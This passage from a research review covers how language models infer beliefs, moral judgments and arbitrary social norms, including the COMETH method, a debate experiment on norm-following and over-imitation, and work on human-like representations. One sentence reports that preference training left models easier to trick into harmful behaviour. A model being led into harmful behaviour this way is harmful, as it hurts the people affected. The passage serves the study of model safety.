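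A system such as AutoToM avoids the second kind of inconsistency because it calculates the inference from the predictions. Those predictions would still change when the task involves films instead of fruit. The two tasks may also be less alike than they look, since waiting 85 minutes is a different sort of burden from walking 50 steps, and Muchovej and colleagues report no answers from people who did both. They tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and acknowledge that others might differ.

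*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of theory of mind. Someone with an associative theory of mind can predict behaviour from cues, while someone with a causal one understands mental states as causes and can plan how to change them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related gap between prediction and action in GPT-4, which could state that two players who prefer different outcomes should take turns, but did not take turns when it played the game.

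Training can improve how well models connect what someone sees to what they believe and do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) rewarded models for writing short if–then rules that state these connections. Average accuracy was 7.2% higher than with the same kind of training without rules. Teaching the models to copy written rules did not reliably help.

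### Learning how context changes a moral judgment

The systems described so far infer beliefs and goals. COMETH, presented in *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), predicts moral judgments and uses the language model for a narrower task. The researchers wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of act: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to comfort, lying for gain, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants read 50 scenarios and chose whether to blame the person who acted, support them or stay neutral, so about 17 people judged each scenario.

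COMETH first uses a language model to reduce each scenario to its main act. It then sorts scenarios about the same act into contexts according to how people judged them. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Of the participants, 59% supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. In the nearest existing context, the averages were 59%, 33% and 8%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is about 0.06, below the threshold of 0.12, so the scenario joins that context. COMETH would have created a new context if the divergence had been above the threshold.

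Finally, the language model reads the contexts and proposes features that distinguish them, such as an armed attacker or a patient's explicit consent. COMETH learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to assign new scenarios to a context.

Morlat and colleagues ran this procedure with the language models Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B. COMETH matched the majority's judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the same models judged the scenarios directly. This gap overstates COMETH's advantage. The direct method's average was no better than guessing at random among the three permitted answers, which would be right a third of the time, partly because Llama often failed to give one of them. Qwen, which did follow the format, scored 44 to 46% on its own. COMETH had also learned from the participants' judgments, which the models working alone had not seen.

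The contexts may be less stable than the threshold suggests, because the researchers chose the threshold using simulated samples of 1,000 judgments. With only 17 judgments, chance alone would push roughly one scenario in eight over it, although a later step merges similar contexts. Still, it is sensible to have the language model suggest what might matter and to use people's judgments to determine how much it does. The designers supplied the six acts and the three possible verdicts.

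### A debate with arbitrary rules

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about euthanasia and theft, so their success with such cases may reflect memory more than inference. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) removes that advantage by using 48 invented norms that models could not have learned from text. Some concern format, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing exactly three paragraphs. Others require made-up words, such as "gramblix" at the beginning of every answer or "drendal" in place of "and".

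A newcomer joins two established agents to debate 50 difficult exam questions. The established agents always follow a norm that nobody explains to the newcomer. If the newcomer's message complies, they share their reasoning, which improves the newcomer's answers. Otherwise, it receives only the words "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and mostly takes part later.

The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and the established agents were both GPT-5 nano. With only a memory of its last ten debates, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, in this memory-only condition did not solve the problem.

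Wynn and colleagues then added a module that edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble the established agents' conversations.
- Infer + Edit first writes down what the norm seems to be, then applies it.
- The contrastive module compares accepted messages with rejected ones.
- The theory-of-mind module estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be.

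All four helped on average, but the results depended heavily on the language model running the module, and also on the kind of norm. Gemma 4 31B complied with the norm 69% of the time, Qwen3 8B 36% and GPT-5 nano 35%. Infer + Edit varied most, from 6% with Qwen to 63% with Gemma.

| Kind of norm | Example | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
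| Insert an invented word | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Use a word at least a given number of times | "AI" at least three times | 42% |
| Replace a word throughout | "drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

These figures combine the ability to infer a norm with the ability to follow it, since an agent may work out that "true" must appear exactly twice and still fail to write such an answer. Some differences have little to do with either ability. With Direct Edit, Qwen followed the norm of beginning messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the equivalent norm for "zorbax" only 2% of the time. In a smaller test with Qwen on six norms, more elaborate reasoning about other minds barely helped. Compliance was 20.0% with the theory-of-mind module and 21.1% when the module also considered what the others thought of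 the newcomer.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

In a second experiment, the established agents also had personal habits. One might add a star to its answers, while the norm required a lightning bolt. None of them refused to talk to a newcomer that left out the star.

The agents copied the habits along with the norm, and the modules that followed the norm best also copied the habits most. One theory-of-mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt but wrote a rule that also required stars, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which take rejections into account, still copied the habits, though somewhat less than Infer + Edit did.

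The evidence needed to tell a habit from a norm was often available. Established members of the community all follow its norms, so if one of them ever answers without a star, stars cannot be required. A Bayesian learner considering both rules would eliminate the one requiring a star after a single such answer. A newcomer could also leave out the star once and see whether the others still replied. A newcomer that copies everything is admitted but never finds out which part of its message got it admitted.

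Some of the copying doesn't count against the models, because Wynn and colleagues instructed the Direct Edit module to make messages consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations, and the habits were among those patterns. The contrastive module provides better evidence, because they told it to look for the minimal rule that explained the rejections.

Next, they made copying harder by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet, but accuracy and compliance fell steeply with nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half.

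This fall was largest for the agents that had copied most before, and the researchers infer from it that the agents kept copying. The sonnets may also have made the real norm harder to spot, which would lower compliance even in a learner that ignored them. The results apply to three fairly small models in the modules and do not show how stronger models would behave.

Children also copy pointless actions, which psychologists call over-imitation. According to research that Wynn and colleagues review, children do this largely because they take the actions to be norms, and they copy less when another explanation is available. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschoolers considered the material cost of copying and copied more selectively. Over-imitation can therefore be a reasonable response to uncertainty. A child who doesn't know why an adult taps a box before opening it loses little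 by tapping it too, but has reason to stop if the loss becomes large.

The comparison with children is indirect because no child took part in the debates. Children can often see what an action is for, but neither a star nor a lightning bolt serves a purpose in an exam answer. The contrast is clearer in how children and agents responded to a downside, which both faced. Preschoolers adjusted to it, and the agents apparently did not.

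### Human-like representations

A learner can also benefit from people's knowledge without a list of norms, if it judges similarity as people do. Suppose someone scolds a robot for stealing sweets. The robot will also avoid stealing money if it represents that as a similar act, but if it groups actions by the length of their descriptions, it may have to steal money before it learns not to.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analysed this with a method called Gaussian process regression, which predicts the value of a new action from similar ones. Suppose the learner knows the values y₀ and y₁ of two actions. The new action has similarity c to each of them, and they have similarity p to each other. The prediction is then:

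ŷ = c (y₀ + y₁) / (1 + p)

If the known values are −10 and −6, c is 0.6 and p is 0.2, the prediction is −8. A learner that sets c at 0.3 predicts −4, an error of 4. A learner that instead sets p at 0.5, an equally large mistake, predicts −6.4, an error of 1.6. Accuracy about how new actions resemble old ones (c) matters more than accuracy about how old ones resemble each other (p), and the study's experiments confirmed this.

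For the experiments, people rated 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, on ten scales including morality, honesty and fairness. Others judged how similar the actions were. The researchers also collected similarity judgments from 16 models that convert text into numbers and from four versions of GPT, up to GPT-4o. They gave each set of judgments to a simple learner that chose actions, received people's ratings as rewards and then was tested on 25 actions it had never tried. Learners whose similarity judgments were closer to people's chose fewer bad actions while learning and did better on the new ones.

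The exception was the scale for an action's difficulty, where human-like similarities made no significant difference for new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person. Human-like similarities were also not the best choice in a control test, where the learner had to predict the number of characters in each description.

The study is good evidence that similarity judgments can carry information about values, but the learning was not especially quick. The learner had 1,000 rounds of feedback on 25 actions, an average of 40 per action. Models with human-like similarities may also be better in other ways. The researchers controlled for this in simulations by corrupting the similarities directly, and performance fell as expected. But they had calculated the uncorrupted similarities from the moral scores the learner had to learn, so the similarities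 already contained much of that information.

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) found that models whose representations were very similar or very dissimilar to those of humans learned better from a few examples than models in between. Making a model's representations only partly human-like may therefore not improve its few-shot learning.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, examined 23 language models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. If a model organised morality as people do, typical examples of care and harm would point in opposite directions in its internal representations, but in 18 of the 23 models they pointed in broadly the same direction. The models also only weakly reflected people's sense that killing is a more typical harm than slapping.

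The researchers then trained four of the models, three versions of Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b, in two ways on the same 251,334 human judgments. Training on preferred and rejected answers raised the accuracy of the models' moral judgments to between 69 and 78%, but left their internal organisation almost unchanged and made them easier to trick into harmful behaviour. Directly training the representations improved the judgments only slightly, but made the models harder to trick. Human-like representations therefore seem to help values carry over to unfamiliar wording. Because the experiment used so many judgments, it provides little evidence about learning from a few.

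*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) found that training a model on one value also affects others, and that the similarity between the model's internal representations of two values helps predict how much training on one will affect the other. A designer could use this similarity much like an overhypothesis, to estimate what a model will learn about honesty from examples of fairness.

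### Familiar norms and local ones

Training on text gives a language model a broad prior over the norms people write about. A rule against taking a neighbour's apples would start with a far higher probability than a rule that "brimble" must replace "because". But as with rules generated from a grammar, the number of observations a learner needs grows much more slowly than the prior shrinks, so a learner can still infer a strange norm if it can include that norm among its hypotheses. The strange norm may even be easier to detect, since hardly anyone says "brimble" by accident.

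In the debates, the harder problem was telling a strange norm from an equally strange habit, and text doesn't help with that. Text would help in an ordinary office, where a newcomer has read about dress codes and badges and has no reason to think that everyone must hum because one colleague does. The debate experiment therefore probably overstates how often similar agents would confuse habits with norms in familiar settings. It is a better guide to places with customs that nobody has written down. Language models also did worse than people at learning the arbitrary norms of *NormGym*.

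A prior from text can also be too strong. In *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers describe a story in which Alice puts her violin in a blue container and her sister moves it while she is out. They had language models predict how people would answer when asked where Alice will look. GPT-5 predicted that 80 to 85% would choose the blue container, but only 59 to 71% did. Depending on the setting, 46 to 62% of its written reasoning mentioned research findings, such as studies in which 80 to 90% of people choose the original container. Its predictions were closer to that published result than to the answers these people gave.

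A value learner could make the same mistake with a village whose customs differ from those in books. Researchers could test for this with norms that reverse familiar ones, such as a rule that guests must start eating before their host. A learner that cannot infer local norms would keep waiting for the host to start. If a learner does switch, the number of meals it had to observe first would indicate how strong its prior is.
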